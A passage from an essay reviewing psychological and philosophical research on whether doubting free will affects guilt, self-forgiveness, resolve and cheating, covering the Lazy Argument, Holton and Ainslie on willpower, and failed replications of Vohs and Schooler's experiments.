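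Frith and Metzinger's description of regret gives this reply some support. On their account, a person who regrets something sees herself as having had several futures open to her, given exactly the same past, and as having started a new chain of causes when she chose. This is the same-past reading, and they regard at least part of this picture of the self as a fiction. But they base their account on what regret is like, and they also warn that the theories people have been taught influence how they report their own experience. As an example of how these theories vary, they cite Danziger's research on the Mopan people of Central America, who punish wrongdoers according to the damage done rather than whether it was intended. Saying "I didn't mean it" is a weak defence there, and people seldom try it. Nobody knows whether the Mopan also experience their own actions differently. If they do, the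 thought that the incompatibilist finds in guilt may be something that only some cultures add to it.

Many compatibilists would instead reject the incompatibilist's claim that blame requires the same-past ability. That dispute is about what people deserve, and we don't have to settle it to say whether people learn from guilt. For Friday, Maya needs only the thought "I would have kept quiet if I had thought about his feelings", which is true even if "I deserve to suffer for this" is false. The practical worry is that people don't separate the two thoughts, so someone who is persuaded to give up the one about deserving to suffer will give up the other as well.

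### Do people who doubt free will learn less from guilt?

Stillman and Baumeister (2010), in *Guilty, free, and wise*, report three studies that suggest belief in free will helps people learn from emotional experiences. People whom the researchers led to disbelieve in free will learned less. The feedback theory, which Baumeister helped to develop, would predict this if guilt makes people reflect only when they see some point in reflecting.

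*The making of might-have-beens* (Alquist et al., 2015) offers a possible explanation. Alquist and colleagues studied counterfactual thoughts, which are thoughts about how an event might have gone differently, such as "if only I had left earlier". They manipulated belief in free will in some studies and only measured it in others, and participants thought about events in their own lives or invented ones. Stronger belief went with more counterfactual thoughts, particularly about how one could have acted differently and achieved a better result. Such thoughts would be the most useful to Maya. If doubts about free will make them rarer, people may draw fewer lessons from what they regret.

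The two papers fit together well, but a text against free will might reduce both counterfactual thinking and learning without one causing the other, for example by putting people off thinking about themselves. Even a clear effect on either would not show that later behaviour changes, because a person may imagine having acted differently, or put a lesson into words, and still fail to act on it. Maya could write a sincere paragraph on Wednesday about what she learned from the quarrel and snap again on Friday.

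The reasoning behind the second paper is also questionable, because a determinist can think "if only I had left earlier" without inconsistency. Alquist and colleagues hold that counterfactual thinking assumes that one situation could have led to several outcomes, which determinism denies. This is correct on the same-past reading, but the thought about leaving earlier describes a different situation. Similarly, engineers who investigate a collapsed bridge can ask whether it would have stood with thicker bolts without supposing that the bridge was free. If people produce fewer such thoughts after reading that free will is an illusion, they may be drawing a conclusion that does not follow from the text, or the text may have suggested to them that nothing they do matters. A better text might prevent either mistake.

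It is also unclear how reliable the findings are. *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences*, by Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, describes the results of such experiments in general as mixed, with some successes and some failed replications. Walton and colleagues cite two later papers as evidence that the effects on behaviour are fragile, but both concern cheating, so they don't settle whether the effect on learning from guilt would replicate.

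### Forgiving more while staying accountable

Walton, Bode and Bastian looked for a benefit of doubting free will in two laboratory experiments, reported in *Undermining free will belief increases forgiveness of self and others* (2026). The University of Melbourne's *Memory, learning, personality and beliefs* summarises the one on self-forgiveness. The researchers asked 260 people to write about a time they had hurt someone and regretted it. Participants then read arguments either for determinism and against free will, or for free will, and rated how ashamed or self-forgiving they felt about what they had done.

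People who had read the arguments for determinism were more self-forgiving by 0.36 of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about determinism would be more self-forgiving about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Walton describes both experiments in Rationale's *Accepting free will doesn't exist may make us less hateful and ashamed*. In the other experiment, 262 people wrote about a time when somebody had hurt them, and those who read the arguments against free will forgave that person more and felt less hatred. Walton reports that participants in both experiments still agreed that they, or the person who had hurt them, were responsible and at fault, and that people should try to avoid causing harm.

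If this is right, it matters because it suggests that people can give up some of the pain of guilt and still judge that they did wrong. But the evidence for intact accountability is weaker than the evidence for forgiveness. Assuming two groups of equal size, an experiment with 260 people has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on self-forgiveness, but only about a 30% chance of detecting an effect half that size. Accountability could have fallen by half as much as shame did, and the researchers would probably have missed it. It is also easier to agree that people should try not to cause harm than to resolve to work on one's own temper.

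The self-forgiveness experiment had no group that read something neutral. The arguments for determinism may have made people more forgiving of themselves, but the arguments for free will may also have made them less forgiving, by reminding them that they could have behaved better. Either effect would produce the same difference between the groups. We should be wary of telling people that free will is an illusion to relieve their shame if the result partly reflects the effect of telling them it is real.

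The participants who forgave themselves more may simply have welcomed an excuse. *Self-serving beliefs about science* proposes that people are more open to scientific explanations of their own bad deeds than of other people's, because these explanations seem to reduce their own responsibility. This can't easily explain the other experiment, in which participants had no guilt of their own to relieve and forgave people who had hurt them. Accountability also reportedly persisted, which counts against this explanation because an excuse is supposed to reduce responsibility.

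In the University of Melbourne's *Unravelling the illusion*, Walton calls the idea that libertarian free will (the kind that determinism would rule out) is illusory "the most important idea in the world". That is a reason to want researchers with less invested in the answer to repeat the experiments, though not a reason to dismiss the findings. Studies of worse deeds would also help, since Walton and colleagues note that the harms people recalled were overwhelmingly fairly minor.

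*Believing versus disbelieving in free will*, a review, also links stronger belief in free will to lower forgiveness of wrongdoers, but it links the belief to greater life satisfaction and less stress as well. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *People who believe in free will tend to feel more positive*, reports research in which stronger believers felt better in everyday life and encouraging the belief may have improved people's feelings. Believing in free will could easily make someone more cheerful on an ordinary day and harder on herself after a quarrel.

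Different parts of forgiveness may also respond differently to beliefs about free will. Carmody and Gordon (2014), in *Mere Civility, or Genuine Forgiveness?*, had 85 students keep a diary for 14 days. Belief in free will correlated with decisional forgiveness (resolving to treat the offender decently), and belief in scientific determinism with emotional forgiveness (the easing of resentment itself). The sample is small and the findings are correlational, but they fit the idea that doubts about free will mainly affect how people feel about a wrong, while belief in free will has more to do with what they resolve to do.

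### Whether less self-blame means less learning

Self-blame includes a judgement, "that was my fault, and I should have thought about him first", and a punishment, the continuing feeling that one ought to suffer for it. Maya needs the judgement to know what to change, but it is much less obvious that she needs the punishment. Experiments on how people punish others suggest that the two can be separated. Walton and colleagues cite work by Gill and Cerce and by Shariff and colleagues in which weakening belief in free will reduced support for punishment meant to make wrongdoers suffer, but not necessarily for punishment meant to deter people or prevent harm. Someone might treat herself the same way, no longer wanting to suffer for the remark but still wanting not to repeat it.

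The pain probably has a use, however. On the feedback theory, it makes people go back over an event. Under the learning rule, a less painful result is a less bad outcome, so Maya would learn the same lesson more slowly if snapping hurt her less. If she feels nothing after snapping, she may never ask what she should have done.

Past a certain point, more pain seems to bring no further learning. Flinders University's *Why forgiving yourself is harder than it sounds* (2025) describes a study that compared the personal stories of 80 people, some of whom had eventually forgiven themselves while others felt they never could. Those who struggled to forgive themselves often said that the event still felt fresh years later, and that they kept replaying it and felt stuck. A person who has replayed the same quarrel a hundred times probably learned all she could from it long ago. The stories don't show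 that self-blame kept people stuck, since those with worse things on their conscience may both blame themselves more and find it harder to move on. But they do count against the idea that the people who blame themselves most must be learning most.

So less self-blame does not necessarily mean less learning, and someone who is already brooding may lose nothing by blaming herself less. I would not conclude more than this, because the forgiveness experiments measured feelings and judgements, not later behaviour.

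Their participants were also recalling things they had done some time before. Many had probably already learned whatever they were going to learn from them, and forgiving themselves in a laboratory would not undo that.

Doubts about free will could do more harm before an act than after it. Of these studies of regret, only the auctions recorded real choices made under its influence, and there people acted on regret they had not yet felt. If Maya comes to expect to forgive herself quickly, the prospect of guilt will restrain her less on Friday. Walton concedes in Rationale that excessive self-forgiveness may reduce the motivation to change. Researchers could test this by giving arguments against free will to some people who had recently hurt a friend and a neutral text to others, then asking the friends a few months later whether they had been hurt again.

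## Effort, resolve and the confusion of determinism with fatalism

On Friday Maya's friend is late again, and a cutting remark comes to mind. Keeping quiet will take some effort, and she is unlikely to make that effort if she expects it to fail. Her beliefs about freedom could therefore affect what she does even if she learned nothing from Tuesday and feels no guilt about it. The argument is short:

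1. People try less hard when they think that trying makes no difference.
2. Some people who come to doubt free will conclude that trying makes no difference.
3. So some people who come to doubt free will try less hard.

Premise 2 is only that people draw this conclusion, not that they are right to. Most philosophers think they are wrong, and people have been making this mistake for more than two thousand years.

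### The Lazy Argument

Cicero's *De Fato*, which the Logic Museum reproduces in Latin and English, applies the argument to a patient who is deciding whether to call a doctor:

1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
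4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Ancient philosophers called this argument lazy, or idle, because anyone who accepted it would have no reason to do anything. Cicero points out that one could reach the same conclusion without using the word "fate", by starting from the idea that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed that everything happens by fate, but he rejected the first two premises. He allowed that some facts are simple. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he may die then whatever he does. But if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it would be absurd to add "whether or not he has an opponent", because nobody can wrestle alone. Chrysippus held that the match and the opponent are fated together, or "co-fated", and so are the recovery and the doctor.

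The comparison is not exact, since patients sometimes recover without a doctor. Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, therefore takes Chrysippus to mean that an event is co-fated with everything needed to bring it about in the actual case. If the doctor's treatment cures this patient, then the call to the doctor was fated along with the cure, and without the call things would have gone differently. Premise 1 may well be true of a mild cold, but that is because colds get better by themselves, not because of determinism. The philosopher R. E. Hobart, quoted in *Compatibilist-Fatalism*, says that tomorrow is fixed "no matter how I struggle" for the fatalist and "through my struggle" for the determinist.

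Soto (2024), in *El argumento perezoso y la respuesta de Crisipo*, argues that this reply does not explain why anyone who believes in fate should feel motivated to act. Hildebrandt describes the related worry that if fate works through my decisions, it also works through my decision to stay on the sofa, and it is hard to see how anyone could reproach me for it. I think the reply does give Maya a reason to try, because trying may be what keeps her quiet, and she can't infer in advance from determinism that she won't. Whether anyone could fairly blame her for not trying is a separate question.

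Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, shifted the dispute to whether our actions are up to us. He argued that if everything has earlier causes, everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. Because he held that something is in our power, he concluded that not everything happens by fate. This is an early incompatibilist argument, and Chrysippus's point about the doctor does not answer it. Carneades could agree that calling the doctor cures the patient and still deny that, if everything is fated, making the call was up to her.

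Alexander of Aphrodisias, an Aristotelian who wrote around AD 200, turned the Lazy Argument into a prediction about belief. He said that people who accept Stoic determinism will give up whatever takes toil and choose easy pleasures. Hildebrandt finds a wager based on this danger in Alexander's work. If we believe determinism and it is false, we may become lazy and do harm, but if we don't believe it and it is true, we lose nothing, because we will do what was necessary anyway. Since we can't know whether it is true, it is safer not to believe it.

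Even if the wager succeeded, it would show only that disbelief in determinism is useful. But the claim that this disbelief does no harm in a deterministic world looks like a small version of the Lazy Argument. What people do in such a world still depends on what they believe, so a false belief can make them act worse than a true one would have. For example, someone who wrongly rejects determinism might punish people more harshly. Anyone making the wager has to compare the harms on both sides, which requires knowing how these beliefs affect people.

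### Holton's explanation

In some experiments, people who had read determinist texts became more likely to cheat or to behave vindictively. The obvious explanation follows Carneades. Readers think that nobody can be responsible without free will, the text persuades them that nobody has free will, and so they feel less bound by morality. Holton (2009), in *Determinism, Self-Efficacy, and the Phenomenology of Free Will*, proposes that they commit the mistake in the Lazy Argument instead. His account runs as follows:

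1. Keeping a resolution takes effort, and people experience it that way.
2. Readers take determinism to mean that such effort is futile, which is really a claim of fatalism.
3. They therefore become less confident that they can keep their resolutions.
4. So they put up less resistance to temptation, including the temptation to cheat.

This explanation does not require readers to have a theory about whether determinism is compatible with responsibility. MIT's *Problems of Philosophy*, a set of course notes from 2010, outlines the same argument. To support premise 1, the notes cite evidence that keeping a resolution raises bodily arousal and becomes harder under stress and fatigue. They also cite "ego depletion", the idea that self-control runs down with use, which has done badly in large replications. But premise 1 requires only that resisting temptation is hard work.

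Readers might easily confuse determinism with fatalism. The notes suggest that mechanical descriptions of the mind encourage this confusion, and claims that scientists can predict people's choices probably do too. The notes illustrate fatalism with Somerset Maugham's story of a servant who meets Death in a Baghdad market and flees to Samarra, where Death had an appointment with him that night. They also quote Rodolphe, who wears down Emma Bovary's resistance by telling her that fate has decided they will be lovers.

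Knowing the future may be a better reason for resignation than determinism is. Holton's *Bibliography*, an annotated list of his papers, summarises an argument that if people could know what was going to happen, trying to influence it might be pointless. If on Wednesday Maya could read a wholly reliable report of Friday's quarrel, it would be hard to see the point of resolving to keep her temper. But Holton thinks there is a strong argument that the future cannot be known in this way, and determinism does not imply that it can.

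Holton's account and the incompatibilist one make different predictions, which MIT's notes propose testing on dieters. Eating a slice of cake is not normally a moral matter, so losing moral responsibility gives a dieter no particular reason to eat it. But if effort seems futile to her, her diet should suffer as much as her honesty. The test isn't decisive, because a dieter who thinks she could not have done otherwise may also forgive her lapses more easily, and so lapse more often.

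A more telling test would compare two texts that argue equally well for determinism, only one of which explains that effort still makes a difference. On Holton's account, the explanation should remove most of the harm. On the incompatibilist account, it should change little, because readers would still think that nobody is responsible. If Holton is right, people need a better explanation of determinism rather than protection from it.

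Holton also needs self-efficacy to fall after people read such a text, which the incompatibilist account does not require.

### Treating tonight as a test case

Holton thinks that people keep resolutions by using a distinct faculty of willpower, and that they can rationally refuse to reconsider them. The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains resolve without any such faculty. On his account, a person resists temptation when she treats today's choice as evidence of how she will make similar choices later. If she gives in today, she has reason to expect that she will give in later too, and so to lose the future rewards of resisting as well as today's.

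Ainslie starts from the observation that people and other animals discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gently. A simple formula of this kind is:

value = amount / (1 + delay in days)

Suppose a drinker wants to cut down. A third drink tonight is worth 6 to her, and a clear head tomorrow is worth 10. The clear head is a day away, and the delay halves its present value to 5. The drink is available now and keeps its full value, so she has it.

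Now suppose she faces the same choice every other evening, five times in all. The table gives the values as she sees them tonight, with totals calculated before rounding.

| Evening | Third drink | Clear head the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| In 2 days | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| In 4 days | 1.20 | 1.67 |
| In 6 days | 0.86 | 1.25 |
| In 8 days | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Total | 10.72 | 11.42 |

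Judged from tonight, the clear head is the better choice on every evening except this one. But when each later evening arrives, the drink will again be worth 6 and the clear head 5, so she will drink on all five evenings if she decides one at a time. If she could choose for all five at once, she would refuse the drinks, because together they are worth 10.72 and the clear heads 11.42.

She can't choose for all five evenings at once, but she may think that the other four will probably go the way tonight goes. Let p be her estimate of the chance that tonight's choice carries over to them. If it doesn't, those evenings will go as they would have anyway, so we can leave them out of the comparison. Refusing is then worth 5 + 6.42p and drinking is worth 6 + 4.72p. Refusing is worth more if 1.69p is greater than 1, so p must be above about 0.59.

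If she puts p at 0.7, refusing is worth 9.49 and drinking 9.31, so she refuses. If she puts it at 0.4, refusing is worth 7.57 and drinking 7.89, so she drinks. The rewards and her impatience are the same in both cases. Only her confidence that tonight's restraint would last differs, and that is a belief about her own control. The example doesn't depend on chance or on a break in the laws of nature. A text that persuaded her that resolutions never make a difference could lower p enough to change what she does.

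The length of the series also matters. With ten evenings in view, p needs to exceed only about 0.35, but with three, even certainty would not be enough. This is a problem if she knows the series will end after five evenings, because by the third evening only two more remain and she will drink regardless of what she believes. If she foresees that, she has less reason to refuse tonight. Resolutions such as "I'm cutting down" avoid the problem because they have no last day.

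### Cause or evidence

The calculation counts the later evenings as part of what is at stake tonight. That is plainly right if tonight's choice helps to cause the later ones, as it would if refusing once made refusing easier. But tonight's choice might only be evidence of the later ones, if her temperament has already settled what she will do on all five evenings. Refusing tonight would then be a good sign about the rest of the week but would not improve it. She might as well have the drink, since refusing would affect only tonight.

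Decision theorists disagree about whether it can be rational to do something only because it would be good news. We can understand resolve without settling this, because a choice that is evidence about later choices can also help cause them. The drinker will remember what she chose tonight and use it to predict what she will do next time. Suppose she considers only the next four evenings each time, so p must still be above about 0.59 for her to refuse, and p starts at 0.65. If she refuses tonight, she gains confidence and p rises to 0.7, so she refuses again in two days. If she drinks tonight, p falls to 0.5, so she drinks again in two days. Tonight's choice now affects the next one by changing what she believes about herself.

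Such a belief can help make itself true, but it can also do damage. One lapse may persuade her that the whole resolution has failed, and she then drinks on evenings when she could easily have refused. Belief also cannot replace capacity. Holton and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge argue that people with an addiction usually retain their self-control but find it extremely hard to use against a craving. Someone in that position may start with p at 0.9, fail repeatedly and correctly lower it.

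On Ainslie's account, a person who thinks "what I do tonight matters for the rest of the week" is often right, partly because she thinks so. This gives Holton's proposal a specific mechanism, although Holton would say that she also has to make an effort. It is still unclear whether determinist texts lower this kind of confidence.

### What determinist texts do to perceived control

*The association between belief in free will, personal control, and life outcomes* (Gooding, 2019) reports a series of online experiments with Americans. The usual text for weakening belief in free will comes from a book by the biologist Francis Crick. The text denies free will, explains decisions by the workings of the brain and attacks religious ideas about the soul. In one experiment, 173 people read either this text or a neutral passage about consciousness, then rated statements such as "I can do just about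 anything I really set my mind to". The two groups gave almost identical ratings, 3.73 and 3.75 out of 5.

In the next experiment, with 115 people, Gooding shortened the text, removed the religious material and added a short biography of Crick. This time participants rated how far people controlled their actions, were free to choose what they did in life and determined their own decisions. Those who had read the anti-free-will text averaged 6.60 out of 9, compared with 7.35 in the other group, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

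Gooding changed the questions as well as the text, so we can't conclude that the shorter text worked better. The new questions are close to asking people whether they have free will. In a later experiment, answers to them correlated at 0.71 with belief in free will, whereas answers to the earlier questions correlated at 0.71 with self-efficacy. So the abridged text lowered people's sense of being the author of their decisions, which is not quite what Holton's account needs, and the earlier questions, which are closer to a measure of self-efficacy, had shown no change.

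Readers also disagree about the main message of the Crick text. When Gooding asked readers what it was, 32% answered that brains, genes, surroundings or something similar limit or control our choices. Another 32% saw a challenge to the idea of the soul, and only 24% saw mainly an attack on free will. If a text like this changes behaviour, it may do so for different reasons in different readers.

Gooding therefore made a video that argued for determinism without mentioning free will, souls or religion. It said that conscious choice is an illusion, that scientists can predict people's choices from brain scans, and that the future is set and nobody can change it. The last claim, at least as most viewers would understand it, is fatalism. A comparison video with almost the same pictures discussed the mystery of consciousness. The final sample was 213 people.

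Viewers of the determinist video rated their belief in free will at 76 out of 100, compared with 82 in the other group. The difference was statistically significant only because Gooding had predicted its direction and used a one-sided test. Neither measure of perceived control fell significantly. Self-efficacy was, if anything, slightly higher after the determinist video, at 4.23 out of 5 compared with 4.08.

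This result counts against Holton's account, because a message so close to fatalism should have reduced self-efficacy if anything would. But there are two reasons not to dismiss the account yet. First, most viewers were unconvinced by the determinist video, rating their agreement with it at 37 out of 100 on average, against 80 for the comparison video. Second, the questionnaire measured people's general confidence in reaching their goals, while Holton's account is about keeping a particular resolution when temptation comes. A dieter may be confident of reaching her goals in general but still doubt that she can refuse cake.

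Viewers who agreed with the determinist video did report less control over their actions than those who agreed with the other video. But Gooding recorded agreement only after the video, so the experiment can't show whether being persuaded reduced their sense of control or whether people who already doubted their control were more likely to be convinced. Viewers with less education also reported less control after the determinist video. This would fit the idea that some of them misunderstood determinism, but the result comes from one of eight such analyses and was only just significant.

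Gooding also let participants skip a short writing task by claiming to have heard of a nonexistent charity. About 13% of those who had watched the determinist video did so, compared with about 25% of the others. Both Holton's explanation and the incompatibilist one predict the opposite. I would not build a new theory on one small result, but it makes it harder to assume that weakening belief in free will reliably makes people give in to temptation.

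### Whether greater confidence changes behaviour

Even if determinist texts did lower self-efficacy, that would change behaviour only if self-efficacy itself affects what people do. People who are confident about a task usually do better at it, but they may be confident because they have done well before. Researchers need to change people's confidence and see whether their behaviour changes.

Sheeran and colleagues (2016) pooled many health psychology experiments on behaviours such as exercise and diet, and found that treatments which raised self-efficacy also changed what people did, by nearly half a standard deviation on average. This is good evidence that confidence matters, but weaker evidence that raising confidence alone changes behaviour, because a programme that makes people surer of sticking to an exercise plan often also teaches them how to exercise or helps them plan for setbacks.

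Belief in free will may also work in ways that have little to do with self-efficacy. Feldman reports research in which it predicted people's outcomes even after accounting for their confidence at work, self-control and locus of control. For well-being, however, Gooding found that belief in free will no longer helped to predict stress once people's sense of choice and control was taken into account. A diary study found the same for daily stress and depression. These findings are all correlational and concern different outcomes, so they could all be right.

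The drinker's calculation suggests one reason why effects on behaviour might be hard to find. If a text lowered her p from 0.9 to 0.7, the change would show up on a questionnaire, but she would still refuse the drink. A drop from 0.62 to 0.57 might barely show up, yet it would lead her to drink. A small loss of confidence would matter most to people who were already close to giving in, so an experiment that averages over everyone could easily miss the effect.

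## Experiments that weakened people's belief in free will

The experiments that Holton set out to explain began in 2008, when two psychologists reported that students cheated more after reading that free will is an illusion. If this is right, scientists who publicly deny free will may be doing harm even if what they say is true. Other researchers had cited the study about 850 times by the time Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues tried to repeat it in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020). Most attempts to repeat it have failed, and what we can conclude from these failures depends partly on the reasons for them.

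### How the experiments work

In nearly all these experiments, one group of participants is given material meant to weaken their belief in free will. Often this is the passage that Gooding used, in which Crick writes that most scientists now regard free will as an illusion. A comparison group reads a passage about consciousness from the same book, *The Astonishing Hypothesis*. In the other common version, participants read fifteen statements and think about each for a minute. Researchers borrowed this technique from Velten, who used it in the 1960s to change people's moods.

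Participants then fill in a questionnaire about free will, which shows whether the text changed what they say they believe. They usually fill in another about their mood, because a gloomy text could change how people behave without changing their beliefs. Finally, they do a task in which they can cheat, help someone or hurt someone. Some experimenters present this task as a separate study so that participants won't connect it with the text.

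If researchers randomly assign people to the groups and the groups then behave differently, the text probably caused the difference. Researchers need a further argument to show that it did so by weakening belief in free will.

### Cheating

Vohs and Schooler (2008) reported two experiments in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*. In the first, 30 undergraduates read one of the two Crick passages and then did 20 long sums in their heads. The experimenter told them that, because of a fault in the program, each answer would appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar. She said nobody would know whether they had pressed it, although the computer was counting the presses, and asked them to solve the problems honestly.

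Students who had read the passage against free will reported weaker belief in free will and let the answer appear on an average of 14.0 of the 20 problems, compared with 9.7 for the others. Students with weaker belief cheated more (a correlation of −0.53). Once Vohs and Schooler took belief into account, the passage a student had read no longer helped to predict cheating. They inferred that the loss of belief had caused the cheating. But the analysis would have given much the same result if the passage had also made students feel, for example, less responsible or less motivated, and those feelings correlated with their answers about free will.

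The evidence for a difference in cheating is also weaker than the published statistics suggest. Vohs and Schooler report a t-value of 3.04, which measures the difference relative to chance variation. With 15 students in each group, the averages and spreads they report give a t-value of only about 2.4. The difference is still statistically significant, but the probability of one this large arising by chance rises from about 0.005 to about 0.02.

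A student who did nothing in this task counted as a cheat, so the passage might have made people passive rather than dishonest. In the second experiment, with 122 undergraduates, cheating took some effort. Three groups pondered statements against free will ("Ultimately, we are biological computers"), in favour of it ("Avoiding temptation requires that I exert my free will") or about neutral facts such as where sugar cane grows. They then worked on 15 problems from practice tests for graduate school, worth $1 each. The experimenter said she had forgotten a meeting and left the students to mark their own answers, shred them and pay themselves from an envelope of dollar coins. Two other groups could not cheat, because the experimenter marked their work. One of these had read the statements against free will, to check whether the statements made people better at the problems.

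Vohs and Schooler published the average payments only as a bar chart. Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 136)* (2018) estimates them at about $10.50 for the students who had read the statements against free will and paid themselves, and between $7.00 and $7.50 for each of the other four groups. The students who read neutral statements therefore showed no sign of cheating, so the statements in favour of free will had no cheating to prevent.

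Because the students shredded their answers, Vohs and Schooler knew only how much each group of two to five people had taken in total. They acknowledge that one or two people in each group may have done all the cheating. The published analysis treated all 119 usable participants as separate data points. Vohs and Schooler later published a corrected analysis with 72 data points, about as many as we would expect if each self-paying group counted once. The overall difference between the five conditions is no longer significant (p = 0.068), but the planned comparison between the suspected cheats and everyone else still is (p = 0.01).

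Vohs and Schooler suggest that doubting free will may leave people thinking "why bother?" when they are tempted, or may simply give them an excuse. The first suggestion is close to Holton's. But his account also requires readers to mistake determinism for fatalism, and the manipulation did not raise scores on the questionnaire's items about fate in either experiment. The samples were small, however, so a modest rise could have gone undetected.

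### Helping and aggression

Baumeister, Masicampo and DeWall (2009) tested whether doubts about free will also affect how people treat one another. In the first experiment, students who had thought about statements against free will said they would be less willing to help in imagined situations, such as meeting a homeless person who wants money. In the second, the researchers measured students' existing belief in free will rather than changing it, and stronger believers offered more help to a fellow student in trouble. In the third, participants prepared food for a stranger after being told that the stranger disliked spicy dishes. Those who had read statements against free will added more hot sauce.

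Baumeister and his co-authors proposed that it takes effort to be helpful and to restrain aggression, and that people fall back on selfish impulses when they doubt free will. Only the hot-sauce experiment tested this by changing people's beliefs and then observing what they did to someone else. The first study recorded only what students said they would do, and the second can't show whether believing in free will made people helpful or was only correlated with helpfulness.

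### Brain signals and the sense of agency

Rigoni, Kühn and colleagues (2011), in *Inducing Disbelief in Free Will Alters Brain Correlates of Preconscious Motor Preparation*, measured the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that scalp electrodes detect before a simple voluntary movement. It was weaker in participants who had undergone an anti-free-will manipulation, and the difference appeared more than a second before they consciously decided to move. Participants could hardly have produced this result to please the experimenters. But a weaker signal does not show that anyone chose or learned differently, and the British Psychological Society quotes the researchers as saying that it is unclear how disbelief would affect intentional effort.

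Rigoni and colleagues speculated that disbelief in free will weakens the sense of agency. The argument about learning depends on such a link, because a general opinion about free will can affect what Maya learns from Tuesday only if it changes how much she sees that particular remark as hers.

Aarts and van den Bos (2011) found that stronger believers in free will show more intentional binding, the apparent shortening of the time between a key press and its tone. To find out whether the belief causes this, Lynn, Muhle-Karbe and colleagues (2014), in *Priming determinist beliefs diminishes implicit (but not explicit) components of self-agency*, tested 51 students twice, a week apart, once after they read the anti-free-will passage and once after they read the neutral one. Binding averaged 77 milliseconds after the anti-free-will passage and 100 after the neutral one. The difference was significant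 only on a one-sided test (p = 0.048), and a two-sided test would have doubled the p-value. Eleven students believed in free will more firmly after reading the case against it. Among the other 40, the difference was larger, with averages of 71 and 107 milliseconds, but the researchers present this comparison as exploratory.

Lynn and colleagues also asked students directly about their sense of agency. The students first learned which colour each of two keys produced on a screen. They then pressed the keys again and rated, from 1 to 4, how sure they were that they, and not the computer, had made a coloured square appear. When the colour was wrong, the average rating fell from 3.1 to 1.7, so the ratings could detect a weaker sense of agency. The Crick passage had no detectable effect on the ratings. Lynn and colleagues conclude that belief in free will affects a basic feeling of control that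 people do not reflect on. Given the doubts about whether binding measures the sense of agency, it is at least as plausible that students who had just read that free will is an illusion still felt that their actions were their own.

Another result seemed more relevant to learning. People doing a fast task usually slow down after a mistake, and in 2013 Rigoni and colleagues reported that the Crick passage reduced this slowing. The same group did not find this change in behaviour in a later study, although a brain signal connected with errors was weaker. Eben, Chen and colleagues then repeated the 2013 experiment online with 400 students, who pressed one of two keys according to the colour of a circle (*Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?*, 2020). The passage lowered belief in free will by about as much as in the original experiment. It did not affect slowing, and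 the data were about seven times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

Eben and colleagues had to test the comparison group first and the anti-free-will group afterwards, so they did not assign people at random, but they measured everyone's slowing before and after the reading. Slowing may not be a sign of care, because participants made more errors just after a mistake than after a correct response, which suggests that the mistake had distracted them. If so, neither the original finding nor the failure to replicate it is good evidence of whether Maya would learn from a quarrel. *Automatic or controlled*, a 2022 experiment, also found no substantial effect of an anti-free-will manipulation on cognitive control.

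### Attempts to repeat the findings on conduct

Zwaan (2013) repeated Vohs and Schooler's first experiment with 152 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The passage changed neither their belief in free will nor how much they cheated.

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), which repeated 100 psychology studies, had planned to repeat the second experiment. The team switched to the first after Vohs and Schooler told them that the effect in the second was smaller than originally reported. In the replication, which had 58 participants, the passage again changed neither belief nor cheating (p = 0.44 for cheating). An experiment of this size has about a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, but less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against a large effect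 than against a moderate one.

The passage used in the earlier replication may have been too hard to follow, or the questionnaire too unreliable. *Many Labs 5*, a registered replication from 2020, tested both possibilities by randomly assigning 621 people either to a close copy of that replication or to a version with clearer arguments and a better questionnaire. The improvements made no difference. Across both versions, belief changed by 0.06 of a standard deviation and cheating by 0.08, neither distinguishable from zero. The confidence interval for cheating extends to 0.22, which is compatible with a small effect but not with one near the original study's 0.88.

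Monroe, Brady and Malle (2017) used statements against free will and found no effect on moral behaviour, blame or punishment. They then varied what participants believed about a particular wrongdoer's capacity to choose, and this changed how much participants blamed him. When people judge someone, they may seldom consult their general opinion about free will and may instead ask whether that person had a choice.

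Nadelhoffer and colleagues ran five online studies with about 2,500 Americans in all. In three of them, participants worked through 15 problems on paper, saw the correct answers and reported their own scores, with $10 bonuses for the ten highest. If weaker belief in free will made people more likely to cheat, the anti-free-will group should have reported higher scores.

| Study | Material | People | Belief in free will | Average claimed score: anti-free-will group / comparison group |
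|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Statements, 30 seconds each | 162 | No fall | Not measured |
| 2 | Crick passage | 283 | No change | 9.5 / 10.3 |
| 3 | Crick passage, with the test before the questionnaire | 268 | No significant change | 9.8 / 10.1 |
| 4 | Statements, 60 seconds each | 804 | Fell by 0.13 SD | Not measured |
| 5 | Statements | 982 | Fell by 0.15 SD | 9.9 / 10.1 |

In all three studies that measured cheating, the anti-free-will group claimed slightly lower scores than the comparison group. None of these differences was significant, and none was in the direction of the original effect. Vohs and Schooler had already acknowledged in a 2014 chapter, written with Nadelhoffer and Eddy Nahmias, that the link between free will beliefs and moral behaviour was more elusive than they had first assumed.

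### Why the findings did not hold up

The original samples were so small that chance could plausibly explain the results. With 15 people in each group, a difference has to be about three-quarters of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. If the Crick passage really raised cheating by a tenth of a standard deviation, only about 6% of experiments this small would give a significant result, and those would exaggerate the effect at least sevenfold.

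Many later studies found effects on other kinds of behaviour, but Nadelhoffer and colleagues explain why these studies support Vohs and Schooler less strongly than they seem to. Researchers can publish a new variation that works as further evidence for the idea, but if it fails, they can blame the variation rather than the idea, and may never publish the result.

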